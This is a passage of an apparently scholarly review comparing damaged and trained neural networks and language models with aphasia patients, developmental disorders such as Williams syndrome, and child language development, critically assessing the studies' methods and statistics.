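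Fridriksson and colleagues do show that noise can give a model error proportions within the range found in patients. This is compatible with the results of Roll and colleagues, because some damaged models can resemble some patients even if the typical damaged model does not. Roll and colleagues compared averages over all ablations, whereas Fridriksson and colleagues looked for the patients nearest to each damaged version, excluded versions that made almost no errors or only one kind, and used tasks with one-word answers, which leave little room for a model to repeat itself.

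### Matching individual pictures

In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) asked whether the same pictures caused the same errors in patients and in a damaged model. They had data from 88 patients with aphasia who had named 175 pictures, most of them many times. They damaged the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA by adding noise of varying extent and strength to each of its 40 layers, using 50 random seeds, and collected about 37 million answers.

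For each type of answer, they ranked the pictures by how often each one led to that answer, once for the patients and once for the model, and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated.

| Type of answer | Example | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "cat" for a cat | 0.50 |
| Unrelated word | "lamp" for a cat | 0.44 |
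| No response | | 0.42 |
| Mixed: similar meaning and sound | "rat" for a cat | 0.41 |
| Nonword similar to the target | "sheeb" for a sheep | 0.35 |
| Semantic: similar meaning | "dog" for a cat | 0.32 |
| Formal: a real word with a similar sound | "mat" for a cat | 0.11 |
| Neologism: nonword unlike the target | | 0.08 |

The first six correlations were statistically significant, and the last two were not. Yang and colleagues use this split as evidence about people. Their argument runs:

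1. According to a theory associated with the psychologist Gary Dell, a speaker first selects a word by its meaning and then assembles its sounds.
2. LLaVA selects between competing words but has no stage that assembles sounds, because its output consists of written word pieces.
3. If the two stages are separate in people, the model's errors should fall on the same pictures as the patients' when they arise in the first stage, but not when they arise in the second.
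4. This is what happened, since formal errors and neologisms depend on sound.
5. Therefore, people have two separable stages.

One attraction of this argument is that the designers of LLaVA were not trying to confirm a theory of word production, whereas Dell's own models had the two stages built in. The prediction in step 3 could also have failed. However, Yang and colleagues made no firm prediction for nonwords or missing responses. Nonwords such as "sheeb" are also errors of sound by definition, yet they matched. Yang and colleagues explain afterwards that a picture's difficulty at the first stage determines whether it produces nonwords, but the theory could have explained a mismatch just as easily.

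### Difficulty, rarity and spelling

The six matches may have a simpler cause: some pictures are hard for both the patients and the model. Suppose that patients fail on three pictures 20%, 40% and 80% of the time, and the model fails on them 10%, 30% and 60% of the time. Suppose also that, on every picture, a tenth of the patients' failures and half of the model's are semantic errors. The patients then make semantic errors 2%, 4% and 8% of the time, and the model makes them 5%, 15% and 30% of the time. The two rankings agree perfectly, even though a failure is no more likely to be semantic on one picture than on another.

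Yang and colleagues accept shared difficulty as the explanation for nonwords, and their other results suggest that it matters more widely. Stethoscopes and microscopes were hard for both the patients and the model, but the patients mostly produced nonwords for them, while the model produced semantic errors or no response. Across all 175 pictures, the patients and the model had the same most common error only when it was no response. A better test would correlate each error's share of the failures on a picture between the patients and the model, which would remove the effect of overall difficulty.

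Difficulty could even explain why the model's formal errors did not match the patients'. Short words such as "cat" sound like many other words, whereas the hardest pictures mostly had long names. If patients make formal errors mainly on short words and the model makes more of them as difficulty increases, the two rankings will differ.

Rarity is a less convincing explanation for the missing matches. Rare errors have unreliable rates for each picture, which pulls the correlation towards zero. But semantic errors matched even though they were rarer than formal ones (2.7% against 6.3%), and the model's rates barely differed between the two halves of the seeds. The patients' rates still need the same check.

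The two groups of errors also differ less sharply than they appear to in the table. The 95% confidence intervals for the correlations overlap, running from 0.17 to 0.46 for semantic errors and from −0.04 to 0.26 for formal errors. One correlation can be significant and another not, even when the two don't differ significantly. Crawford and colleagues' definition of a dissociation requires a significant difference between a patient's scores. When the noise was in layer 19, the correlation for formal errors reached 0.27. Choosing the highest of 40 layers exaggerates that correlation, but it's hard to reconcile with the claim that the correlation for formal errors stayed near zero at every depth.

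Step 2 is open to question because written words carry information about sound. English spelling is about 80% regular, and "cat" and "mat" share letters as well as sounds. Yang and colleagues reply that a model's word pieces reflect how often letters occur together, and that for the names of these pictures, similarity in word pieces is almost unrelated to similarity in sound. This shows that the word pieces don't encode sound, but a model may still learn which words sound alike from rhymes and pronunciation guides in its training text. Yang and colleagues also argue that if letters could stand in for sounds, formal errors would have matched. This argument is circular, because step 2 is supposed to explain why they didn't match.

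### Which results survive a change of software

The most serious difficulty is in the study's own supplement, where Yang and colleagues tested four other vision-language models, each with 7 billion parameters, using different software to run and damage them. In each model, only one or two types of answer matched the patients' answers. The original 13-billion-parameter model did just as badly when they ran it with this software. The smaller models' errors with this software were nearly all unrelated words, so there were hardly any semantic or formal errors to compare.

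The six matches therefore can't be a stable property of LLaVA's design, which the argument from a missing part requires them to be. Correct answers did match in all four smaller models, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.27, although these were the best values from a search over thousands of settings. So the finding that holds up best when the software changes is that patients and damaged models tend to do badly on the same pictures, which could happen without any shared internal organisation.

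Even a perfectly replicated split would not establish step 5. It would show that patients' formal errors depend on something LLaVA lacks, probably information about sound. People might use that information in a separate stage, or in a single process that handles meaning and sound together. LLaVA differs from a person in many other ways, so the missing sound stage is only one possible explanation for the split.

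As a more direct test, Yang and colleagues propose adding a part trained on speech to a vision-language model and checking whether the model then makes formal errors on the same pictures as the patients. The comparison model should have an added part of the same size trained only on text, and both models should run on the same software. If only the model with the speech-trained part came to match the patients, its knowledge of sound would be the likely reason. Researchers could then remove the speech-trained part to see whether the match for formal errors disappears while the match for semantic errors remains.

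## Developmental disorders compared with adult brain damage

Adults with aphasia used language normally until an injury damaged their brains, whereas children with a developmental disorder never acquired the ability they lack. Yet the two groups' test scores can look much the same. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith (2002), in *Are developmental disorders like cases of adult brain damage?*, quote the neuropsychologist Christine Temple, who thought that in certain disorders of reading, writing and arithmetic, a specialist who saw only the data could not tell the adults from the children.

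Some children with no brain injury have reading difficulties similar to those of the brain-damaged adults KT, who misread irregular words, and WB, who could not read invented ones. Psychologists who attribute the adults' difficulties to damage to one of several reading routes often argue that the same route failed to develop in the children.

In 1999, the psychologist Steven Pinker extended this reasoning to genes. Children with specific language impairment have poor grammar but normal intelligence. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, have low intelligence but seem to have good grammar. Pinker called this pair a "genetic double dissociation".

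### From a missing ability to an inborn part

The inference from such a child to an inborn part runs:

1. A child is impaired at task A but scores normally on task B.
2. Apart from the impaired component, the child's mind has developed as usual.
3. So the normal score on B comes from the normal process, and the low score on A comes from a component that failed to develop.
4. Therefore, the normal mind has a component that A needs and B does not.
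5. The cause of the impairment, such as a genetic fault, was present from the start.
6. Therefore, the component is inborn.

Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith challenge premise 2, which they call "residual normality". The corresponding premise for adults is safer, because the rest of the mind developed normally before the injury. A child who has trouble converting letters into sounds may come to rely on whole words instead, and the whole-word route may then develop differently too.

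The psychologists Jackson and Coltheart defended the inference in 2001 by separating the question of what is wrong with the child's mind now from the question of whether an injury, a gene or poor schooling caused it. They argued that researchers can answer the first without answering the second. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith accept this in principle, but they point out that "the letter-to-sound route is impaired" usually means that this route is impaired and the others work normally. The claim that the other routes work normally is about how the child developed, so it needs its own evidence.

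They allow that residual normality may sometimes hold, and consider it more plausible for broad divisions of the mind than for two ways of reading a word.

Another weakness of step 6 is that a genetic fault can affect a single ability without the gene being *for* that ability. In *Development itself is the key to understanding developmental disorders*, Karmiloff-Smith (1998) describes a Costa Rican family in which about half the members began to go deaf at around age 10. The press reported that a gene for hearing had been found, but the gene helps to control the assembly of actin, a protein that gives cells their rigidity. Other cells can tolerate the mutation's slight effect, but the hair cells of the ear are unusually sensitive to a loss of rigidity.

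Karmiloff-Smith's alternative is neuroconstructivism, the view that genes supply fairly general starting points and that specialised parts emerge as the brain develops and processes particular kinds of input. She illustrates it with a network in which two channels received identical input and differed only in how fast their activity could change. After training, the fast channel represented where objects were and the slow one what they were. Some brain-damaged adults can locate objects but not identify them, and others show the reverse. Two parts like these could therefore develop from one small difference in speed.

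### The same damage before and after training

Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith tested whether timing matters by damaging the same kind of network either before or after it learned. The network had 50 hidden units and learned the past tenses of 500 invented verbs, of which 410 took the regular ending and most of the others changed their vowel, as "hide" becomes "hid". Because Bullinaria and Chater had found misleading dissociations in very small networks, Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith enlarged theirs by repeating the code for each sound five times. The undamaged network got every regular and vowel-changing verb right, and gave 77% of new verbs the correct regular ending.

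The researchers removed connections at random, added random noise to the hidden units, or made the activation curve steeper by dividing each unit's weighted sum by 0.25 before applying the curve. In the textbook unit from the background section, this division would raise the output from 0.70 to 0.97.

| Change | Before or throughout training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Connections removed | With 80% removed, about 90% of regular verbs are right | With 2.5% removed, about 90% of regular verbs are right |
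| Noise in hidden units | At a strength of 0.2, the network learns nothing | At a strength of 0.7, the network still gets some verbs right |
| Steeper activation curve | Little effect | Exceptions fall from 100% to 30%, regular verbs only slightly |

Removing even a few connections harms a trained network because they store its knowledge, whereas an untrained network loses only some of its capacity and can use the rest to learn. Noise does more harm when it is present during learning, because the network never gets a reliable version of what it has to learn, while a trained network can tolerate some disturbance. If the curve relating a unit's input to its output is steep from the beginning, the weights adapt to it, but they no longer suit it if it becomes steep after training.

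The timing of the damage also changed the profile of scores. With noise throughout training, one set of networks got 90% of regular verbs and 69% of exceptions right. With stronger noise added after training, the scores were 87% and 79%. When the researchers removed connections and compared networks with the same score on regular verbs, those damaged before training did worse on exceptions but better on new verbs than those damaged afterwards. Regular verbs are numerous and follow one pattern, so they take up most of the capacity left when learning begins.

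Other models give a more mixed picture. Harm and Seidenberg added noise to the part of a reading network that handles speech sounds. The impairment took the same form whether they added the noise during training or afterwards, but they used about ten times as much in the trained network. In models of the past tense, disturbing the information about word meanings after training impaired exceptions, while similar damage before training only delayed learning them. These comparisons used separate models that differed in detail, so Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith ran their own.

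Temple and Clahsen (2002), in *How connectionist simulations fail to account for developmental disorders in children*, object that a network with one mechanism can't be used to test residual normality, because when that mechanism is damaged, nothing else remains that could develop normally.

### When one route takes over from another

Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith's second network had a direct route from inputs to outputs and an indirect route through 20 hidden units. The direct route learns faster but has difficulty with exceptions. The trained network relied more on the direct route for regular verbs and more on the indirect route for exceptions, although nobody had assigned verbs to routes. The researchers established this by removing half the connections in each route and comparing the losses in performance.

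They then damaged one route before training. The other route took over part of its function and performed its own slightly worse. With 60% of the indirect route's connections gone, the network got 99% of regular verbs right instead of 100%, and with 90% gone it got 95%. Removing half of a route's connections after training also did more harm in networks with early damage than in the others, even when the early damage had left their scores reasonably good.

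For comparison, the researchers guaranteed residual normality by training the direct route only on regular verbs and the indirect route only on exceptions, so neither could take over from the other. When they damaged the indirect route, both kinds of network could show much the same profile, with performance largely intact on regular verbs and impaired on vowel-changing verbs. The table shows whether this profile is good evidence that the two kinds of verb depend on separate processes.

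| Damage to the indirect route | Residual normality holds | Residual normality does not hold |
|---|---|---|
| After training | Yes | Yes, but they are only partly separate |
| Before training | Yes | No |

In the one case where the answer is no, a direct route that has also learned exceptions produces the good score on regular verbs, with help from what is left of the indirect route. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell this case from the other three.

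Some critics thought the training method guaranteed the result. It corrects whatever error remains in the output, so an error left by the damaged route automatically changes the intact one. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith (2002) respond in *Residual normality* that brains also learn from errors. They had considered four rival models of the past tense and concluded that none would show residual normality. This conclusion was a judgement about how the models would behave, so it is weaker evidence than the simulations.

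They also describe systems in which residual normality could hold. One is a network that learns to reach for objects, with one channel for shape and colour and another for position. If the position channel fails, the other can hardly replace it, because colour does not indicate where an object is. Strong competition between parts might also prevent one from taking over another's work, but only if the surviving parts ignore the inputs that the missing part would have handled. In Rossigneux and Haroun's network of competing groups, every image goes to some group, so the remaining groups would probably learn the images that the missing group would have handled.

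### Williams syndrome

Williams syndrome results from the loss of about 25 genes from one copy of chromosome 7. People with it typically have an IQ of 50 to 60 and do very poorly on spatial and numerical tasks. But many have large vocabularies by adolescence, do relatively well on standard grammar tests and score in the normal range on face recognition tests. Pinker proposed that one of the missing genes helps to build the brain's networks for spatial reasoning, and that the others are not needed for language or recognising faces.

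Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith (2005), in *Can Developmental Disorders Reveal the Component Parts of the Human Language Faculty?*, dispute both the strength of language in Williams syndrome and the explanation for it. Good language in an adult with an IQ of 58 seems less remarkable if that adult has a mental age of nine, because typical nine-year-olds already speak very well. Most people with Williams syndrome who have good vocabulary and grammar have a mental age of seven to nine. This weakens the case that their language is independent of their general intelligence, but it doesn't remove the gap between their language and their spatial skill. In one study, children with the syndrome used more complex sentences than expected from their spatial scores.

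Language is a strength in many adults with Williams syndrome, but not in infants. Studies from at least four laboratories, including Paterson and colleagues (1999), found that children with the syndrome start to acquire language surprisingly late. Infants with the syndrome are 10 to 20 months behind others in picking out words from continuous speech. Toddlers have trouble understanding what pointing refers to, and pointing is one of the ways children learn new words. Several findings suggest that their language does not then develop along the normal path, as it should if an inborn language component simply matured late. For instance, their brain responses do not show the usual difference between grammatical words, such as "the", and words with more content.

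Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith also argue that the profile is too finely divided for genes to explain. Of 77 people with the syndrome, only 18% passed the relative-clause section of a grammar test, and only 5% passed the section on embedded sentences. Those sentences may simply be more difficult, so this is weak evidence of separate abilities. Other contrasts are harder to explain that way. People with the syndrome are relatively good at learning words but poor at repeating invented ones, and they know categories such as animals better than they know words for relations in space and time. It is unlikely that a separate genetic event caused each of these differences.

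Face recognition provides the clearest evidence that a normal score can come from an unusual process. Analysis of individual test items showed that people with Williams syndrome did better on faces they could recognise from a single feature than on faces that required attention to how the features were arranged. People without the syndrome showed no such difference. Brain recordings from people with the syndrome also lacked the normal developmental shift of face processing towards the right hemisphere. None of this was visible in the total score, so a researcher who assumed residual normality would have had no reason to look further.

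The other half of Pinker's pair may also have a less specific origin. Karmiloff-Smith suggests that a slight delay in how infants process rapid changes in sound could disrupt their grammar and then disappear before anyone tests for it. The neuroscientist Paula Tallal, in another commentary on the 2002 article, cites a study that measured this kind of processing in infants at seven and a half months. Together with the child's sex, the measurement accounted for about 40% of the variance in language scores at age three but did not predict non-verbal scores.

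However, poor hearing doesn't always have such effects. Briscoe, another commentator, reports that children with hearing loss averaged 107 on a word-reading test, close to the 111 of typical children, while children with specific language impairment averaged 76. These results show that an early problem with sound need not spread to every skill that depends on it. They don't refute Karmiloff-Smith's suggestion, which is about slow processing of sounds and grammar rather than hearing loss and reading.

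### Temple and Clahsen's defence

Temple and Clahsen maintain that no developmental disorder has been shown to produce a mind with a fundamentally different organisation. In their view, evidence against residual normality would have to be a component that normal minds don't have. They apply this test to face recognition in Williams syndrome. Typical children first recognise faces from single features and later learn to use the arrangement of the features as well. People with the syndrome can use only single features, so Temple and Clahsen conclude that one normal component is present and another is missing.

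They also cite children whose deficits seem highly selective. Some know number facts with 95% accuracy but can't carry out arithmetic procedures, while others have mastered the procedures but don't know the facts. One person, Dr S., was severely impaired at recognising faces but excellent at recognising written words.

In response, Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith say they claimed only that atypical brains are unlikely to learn by the same specific mechanisms, not that they are fundamentally different. When people with Williams syndrome process pictures by their features, their brain activity differs from that of other people who do so, including people with autism, who favour the same strategy. The shared strategy therefore does not show that these groups share a normal component. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith add that standard tests measure only normal abilities, so a new ability would be missed.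 They suggest two possible examples of new abilities, which are the ability of some autistic people to calculate the day of the week for any date, and synaesthesia, in which one sense triggers experiences in another.

Both sides can protect their position from the evidence. Researchers can often describe an unusual process as a normal one with something missing if they divide the normal process finely enough. Temple and Clahsen do this with faces, but in doing so they give up the original claim that face recognition as a whole is intact. Their opponents can always suggest that a more sensitive test would reveal something unusual behind a normal score. The opponents respond to the arithmetic cases in much this way, but offer no evidence that those children retrieve number facts in an unusual way. Comparing the children's response times and errors with those of typical children would be one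 way to find out.

The two sides disagree about whether people with Williams syndrome have particular difficulty with past-tense exceptions. Clahsen and Almazan reported in 1998 that four children with the syndrome did. Thomas and colleagues then tested 21 people and found no such selective deficit once they had allowed for overall language ability. Temple and Clahsen reply that averaging across a wide range of ages can hide the effect, and that further cases confirm it. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith answer that Clahsen and Temple's own reanalysis of the larger group found deficits in both regular verbs and exceptions. Pinker's genetic double dissociation also relies in part on this disputed difficulty with exceptions.

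Ramus, a dyslexia researcher, defends a narrower version of residual normality. He accepts that the two main reading routes can't develop independently, but argues that a deficit in representing speech sounds can leave other abilities intact. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith welcome this as a testable account of development, though they want researchers to follow at-risk children from infancy instead of using adults to infer how the disorder developed.

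### Which comparison fits a network

Disabling attention heads in a trained network, as in *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, resembles adult brain damage. Training a network with altered data, design or objective, as Chen and colleagues did with BERT, resembles a developmental disorder.

A weakness in an ordinary trained model resembles neither a developmental disorder nor adult brain damage. A language model that writes well but counts badly has not been damaged, and there is no normal version of it that counts well. Calling the weakness a deficit compares the model with people or with what its users want. Other training runs of the same design can sometimes provide a norm. If 49 of 50 runs learn to copy a sequence, the remaining run has developed abnormally by that standard, even though it differs from the others only in its random seed.

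*Von Economo neurons enable reliable social skill acquisition* (Keskin, 2026) directly compares removal at different times. The idea came from a rare type of brain cell that is lost early in one form of adult dementia and may be reduced during development in autism. The study used a network of 2,000 units that communicate in brief pulses, with 40 extra units that provided a shortcut from input to output. The network had to tell patterns with many pulses from patterns with few, which is not a social task despite the paper's title.

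With the extra units, 49 of 50 networks learned the task, compared with 35 of 50 without them. The networks that succeeded without them were just as accurate, at about 99%. In a separate set of 20 networks that had learned with the extra units, removing the units made no difference in 16, but one fell from 99% to 62%. The units therefore seemed to matter more for learning the task than for performing it. The steeper activation curve showed the opposite pattern, doing harm only after training.

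The size of the effect is uncertain. Only two of the first 25 networks without the extra units failed, compared with 13 of the last 25. Chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in 500 times, so something other than the seed may have changed during the experiment. Keskin also claims that removing the units is most harmful partway through training, when the rest of the network has come to depend on them but has not finished learning. One network learned the task when it never had the units and when it lost them after 10 passes through the data, but not when it lost them after five. This fits the claim, but only four runs failed in this way. In the same experiment, all 13 networks that lost the units at the outset succeeded, which would happen only about 1% of the time if the true failure rate were 30%, as in the main experiment.

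The effect of early damage also depends on where it occurs. *Exploring a Cognitive Architecture for Learning Arithmetic Equations* (2024) describes an attempt to imitate dyscalculia, a developmental difficulty with arithmetic, by removing units from a small model before training. The part that encoded the numbers from 0 to 81 still learned them all without 40% of the units in one layer, but the part that stored sums began to fail when it lost more than 10% of its hidden layer.

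Removing a part before training therefore tests something different from removing it afterwards. Suppose the part missing from copy P, which lost addition but kept verb agreement, is an attention head. Researchers could train new models without that head. If these learned to add as well as the original, models of this design would be able to learn addition without the head, even though the original relied on it once trained. If they failed, the head might carry out addition itself or only help other parts to learn.

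Researchers would need to train models from many seeds, with and without the head, because some runs fail by chance. As with ablations, they should also match the models on the severity of the impairment rather than the amount removed, since removing the same part can do far less harm before training than after.

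## Training compared with child development

An ordinary training run, without damage or altered data, can be compared with typical child development. A child and a network both start out able to do very little and acquire different abilities at different times. But the idea that networks develop like children combines several claims, any of which could be true without the others. A network might learn things in the same order as a child, build its later abilities on the same earlier ones, come to understand people through the same steps, or find learning easiest during the same early period.

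### The order of learning

In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) trained 48 networks of GPT-2's design from different random seeds and tested each one every 100 training steps. Each of the 96 tests consisted of sentence pairs, and a network got a pair right if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. The networks improved in much the same order on the 64 tests that all of them eventually passed, with an average correlation of 0.74 between networks.

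Evanson and colleagues took the children's order from a study of 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 to 71 months. A construction counted as learned if it occurred in a recording of the child's spontaneous speech. Only three constructions had a matching test for the networks: simple sentences, questions with words such as "what", and relative clauses, as in "The boy that I saw sang". In 46 of the 48 networks, subject-verb agreement appeared in these constructions in the order the children learned them.

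Three constructions can be learned in six orders, so Evanson and colleagues put the probability of this result arising by chance at (1/6)^46. That calculation treats the networks as independent, but they shared a design and a training text and tended to learn things in the same order anyway. An order unrelated to children's would still match it one time in six, and would then match in nearly every network. The 46 networks show that the order is stable, but the similarity to children rests on a single ordering of three constructions.

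It is also doubtful that the networks had learned the third construction. A network that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun will often be right by luck, because that noun and the true subject often match in number. When the two nouns differed in number, the networks did not get above chance on relative clauses and barely reached chance on questions. A larger GPT-2 trained on far more text got over 75% of these cases right.

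The order also depends on the definition of "learned". When Evanson and colleagues ranked all the tests, they counted a test as learned once a network reached 90% of its own final accuracy on it. A network that ends at 95% has to reach 85.5%, while one that ends at 55% has "learned" the test at 49.5%, which is no better than guessing. By this measure, agreement in simple sentences was among the last things learned, and one kind of long-distance question was among the first.

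Even strong evidence that children and networks learn constructions in the same order would not show that they learn in the same way. Simple sentences are more common than relative clauses and require fewer operations, and either fact could lead almost any learner to learn them first. Researchers could test the role of frequency by training networks on text in which relative clauses are as common as simple sentences. If the networks still learned simple sentences first, frequency could not be the cause.

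Vocabulary allows a comparison over many more items. Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, trained small GPT-2 models on transcripts from cameras worn by young children and on synthetic conversations with children. They asked whether the order in which the models learn words helps predict the age at which children learn them, beyond a baseline prediction from each word's frequency, concreteness and word class.

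They judged the improvement by AIC, a score that falls as the fit improves but rises by 2 for each extra predictor, so lower is better. They required a fall of more than 2. Adding the models' word order raised the score by 0.66, because the better fit lowered it by only about 1.34 and the extra predictor added 2. After allowing for the baseline, the correlation between the models' order and the children's ages was −0.085, so the order accounted for less than 1% of the remaining variation.

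In a separate analysis of 20 children, a model trained on a child's own recordings was slightly better than a baseline at distinguishing words the child could say from words the child could not. The model improved AUC by 0.023, but word frequency alone improved it by 0.030, and the model's advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for frequency. All the recordings together contained only 4.67 million words, while children hear tens of millions in their early years, so models with more input might do better.

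The same study shows how much of a model's resemblance to a child's world can come directly from its input. Feng and Frank trained separate models on 100,000 words from each of 16 children. Each model predicted speech from its own child's surroundings better than speech from the others', by an average of 0.77 bits per word, so it typically gave the right word about 1.7 times as much probability. A simple model that only counts sequences of up to five words, and so does not develop like a child, gave largely the same results as the networks on which children's surroundings were most alike (a correlation of 0.91).

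### Abilities that infants have

Developmental psychologists use the term "core knowledge" for a basic understanding of objects, actions, number, space and social relations that appears very early in life. If children build later abilities on this foundation, a network might need it too. Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, tested this by giving 230 models 1,503 questions about pictures and videos. The questions covered 12 abilities, arranged according to Jean Piaget's stages of child development.

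On average, the models did worse on abilities that children acquire early than on those that children acquire late. Scores on most of the early abilities also rose less with model size, and scores on taking another person's visual perspective fell. The table shows four of the abilities, earliest first.

| Ability | People (%) | GPT-4o (%) | QVQ-72B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that hidden objects still exist | 88 | 53 | 53 |
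| Seeing what others see | 92 | 43 | 83 |
| Understanding what others want | 82 | 85 | 31 |
| Using tools | 92 | 97 | 95 |

GPT-4o fits the general finding, but QVQ-72B and six others of the 30 models whose scores Li and colleagues list individually have the opposite profile on the two social abilities, so the average trend does not describe every model. GPT-4o and QVQ-72B form a complete crossover, although neither is damaged. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and later ones may have different profiles.

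The classification of abilities as early or late is also open to dispute. In *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, Luo, Li and Deng (2025) defend the general idea that complex abilities grow out of simple ones, but acknowledge that disagreements about when children acquire abilities have led many psychologists to give up the idea of fixed stages.

A model that really understood intentions but could not take another person's perspective would show that a learner can acquire the first ability without the second, but not that children do. The model might also have passed the test of intentions by using a shortcut. To detect shortcuts, Li and colleagues altered 45 of their pictures or videos so that the same question had the opposite answer. For example, a model might have learned to say that a bridge that seems to narrow with distance has a constant width. If it says the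 same about a bridge that really narrows, it is not using the picture. Many models, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals but scored below chance on the altered versions.

Researchers have offered several explanations for the deficits. One is that people are born with specialised faculties that networks lack. Luo and colleagues reply that early knowledge need not be inborn, and that a network might learn from data what people inherit through evolution. A second explanation is that these models have no bodies, so they learn about objects from text and pictures rather than by handling them, as children do. A third is that models are trained on simple and complex material together, whereas children meet simple things first.

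Some evidence bears on the third explanation, although it concerns grammar, not objects. The BabyLM challenge is a yearly competition to train language models on at most 10 or 100 million words. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that participants who ordered their training texts by difficulty, for instance by sentence length, did not get consistently better models. Orders based on how each text affected the model's own predictions worked better, but parents could not arrange a child's experience that way.

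The models may also have the knowledge but fail to use it in the test. When Li and colleagues put a short description of the relevant concept before each question, accuracy rose by more than 6%, the largest gain from any of their prompts. A short description is unlikely to teach a model that hidden objects still exist, so it probably helped the model use what it had already learned. The researchers concede that their multiple-choice questions also require language, counting and object recognition. Psychologists test infants without such questions, inferring what they know from where they look and for how long.

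Luo and colleagues propose training models on large numbers of simulated scenes from classic experiments, such as Piaget's task in which a child picks the picture that shows how three model mountains look to a doll on the other side. This would test whether networks can learn to take perspectives at all. But a model trained on thousands of mountain scenes may learn only about mountain scenes, so the final test would have to look quite different from the training. To find out whether perspective-taking is a prerequisite for other abilities, researchers would also need a comparison model given the same amount of unrelated training.

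### Understanding what others believe

Children can usually report the facts of a story before they can work out what a mistaken character believes. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) looks for this sequence in checkpoints of two model families, OLMo 2 and Pythia. In one of its 192 passages, David puts wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge, either while he is out or while he watches. The passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the", and the researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to "garage" and "fridge".

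The Pythia models, which were trained on about 300 billion tokens, performed at chance at every size. Only the two larger OLMo 2 models rose above chance, and they did so late in training. These models have 7 and 13 billion parameters and were trained on about 4 and 5 trillion tokens, respectively. The table gives the larger model's accuracy, averaged over its checkpoints.

| Ending | David missed the move (%) | David saw the move (%) |
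|---|---|---|
| With "thinks" | 67.5 | 50.3 |
| Without "thinks" | 29.5 | 78.1 |

The word "thinks" pushed the model towards the old location even when David knew about the move, so the 67.5% does not by itself show that the model understood false beliefs. A model that ignored what David had seen would average 50% across each row, however strongly it preferred one location. The actual averages are about 59% and 54%, so the model took some account of his knowledge, though much less than the best cell suggests. These figures include early checkpoints that could not do the task at all. By the end of the first stage of training, the model was slightly above chance even in the hardest case, where David missed the move and the ending did not mention his thoughts, and later training improved this further.

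Rivière and colleagues also asked the 13-billion-parameter model about the facts, such as where the object was at the end and who had moved it. Accuracy on most of these questions rose earlier and ended higher than accuracy on questions about beliefs. This could be because tracking beliefs requires following the facts, or because questions about facts are easier.

Two results fit badly with the idea of a prerequisite. The model could not reliably identify who had put the object in its original place and tended to name the character who moved it later. It also gave wrong answers about what that character believed, although somebody who moves the wine to the fridge knows that it is there. The model was more likely to make this mistake when the *other* character had a false belief. A child who understood David's mistake because she had followed the story would be unlikely to get Marta's belief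 wrong.

If the sequence in models matched the one in children, it would support the view that exposure to language can produce some sensitivity to beliefs. It would not show that children acquire theirs this way, because the model needed far more language than anyone hears in a lifetime. A more direct test of the prerequisite would interfere with the model's ability to follow facts during training and check whether its grasp of beliefs still develops. Chen and colleagues ran this kind of test for grammar by discouraging BERT from attending to grammatical relations.

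### Sensitive periods

People usually find it harder to learn a second language after early childhood. Learning the first language may fix in place connections that the second would need, or the brain may become less changeable with age regardless of what it has learned. Networks can help separate these explanations because an ordinary network does not mature. If a network also had trouble with a late second language, learning alone would be enough to cause the difficulty.

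Constantinescu and colleagues tested for a sensitive period in 2025 by training language models on pairs of languages and varying when the second one began. A late start did not make the second language harder to learn. The researchers could create a sensitive period by adding a penalty, partway through training, for changing the existing weights. Their results count against the idea that every statistical learner will develop a sensitive period. They are compatible with maturation causing the sensitive period in people, but they don't establish it.

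Experiments that introduce a language late in training need a carefully chosen learning rate. Feng and Frank, for example, lowered theirs over each run to a tenth of its peak, which is a common kind of schedule. Training would then change the weights much less near the end of a run than at the peak, so a network would learn a language introduced near the end slowly just because of the schedule. Someone who overlooked this might think the network had developed a sensitive period by itself.

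### A model that talks like a two-year-old

A fully trained language model might say "Want juice" when asked to speak as a two-year-old, "Where daddy going?" as a three-year-old, and a sentence with a relative clause as a four-year-old. Its answers could follow the order of child development more closely than the checkpoints of any training run do. They might even contain mistakes typical of children, such as "goed" for "went".

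All three answers come from the same weights, so the sequence can't show how those weights changed during training. The model was trained on transcripts of children's speech and books about children, and the answers show how well it has learned what children of each age sound like. Similarly, the steered models in the aphasia section could talk like patients without having lost an ability. To see how the model developed, researchers have to test its earlier checkpoints.

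Training a new model on the same text, with all child speech and all descriptions of children removed, would show the difference between imitating a child and the model's own course of learning. The new model should be much worse at imitating a two-year-old. But it would still pass through a series of checkpoints, and it might learn simple sentences before relative clauses, as the original did.

### What experiments can and cannot change

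Training a network differs from child development in several ways that limit every comparison between the two. Researchers can reduce some of these differences by changing the network or its training.

| Difference | Child | Typical language model | What researchers can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of input | 10 to 100 million words in early development | 1 to 10 trillion words | They can train on fewer words |
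| Kind of input | Speech, with gestures and visible objects | Mostly written text | They can use transcripts and video, but these record only part of a child's experience |
| Repetition | Hears each utterance once | May go through the same text several times | They can limit training to one pass |
| Order | Speech becomes more complex with age | Simple and complex text mixed | They can sort the text |
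| Growth | A brain that grows and matures | A fixed number of units and layers | They can add units or make weights less changeable during training |
| Starting state | A brain shaped by evolution | Random weights | They can build in a guess about what is inborn |
| Goals | Many, including food, comfort and company | Predicting the next token | They can add other objectives, but not a child's needs |
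| Body | Acts and feels the results | None | They can use a robot or a simulated body, which is still very unlike a child's |

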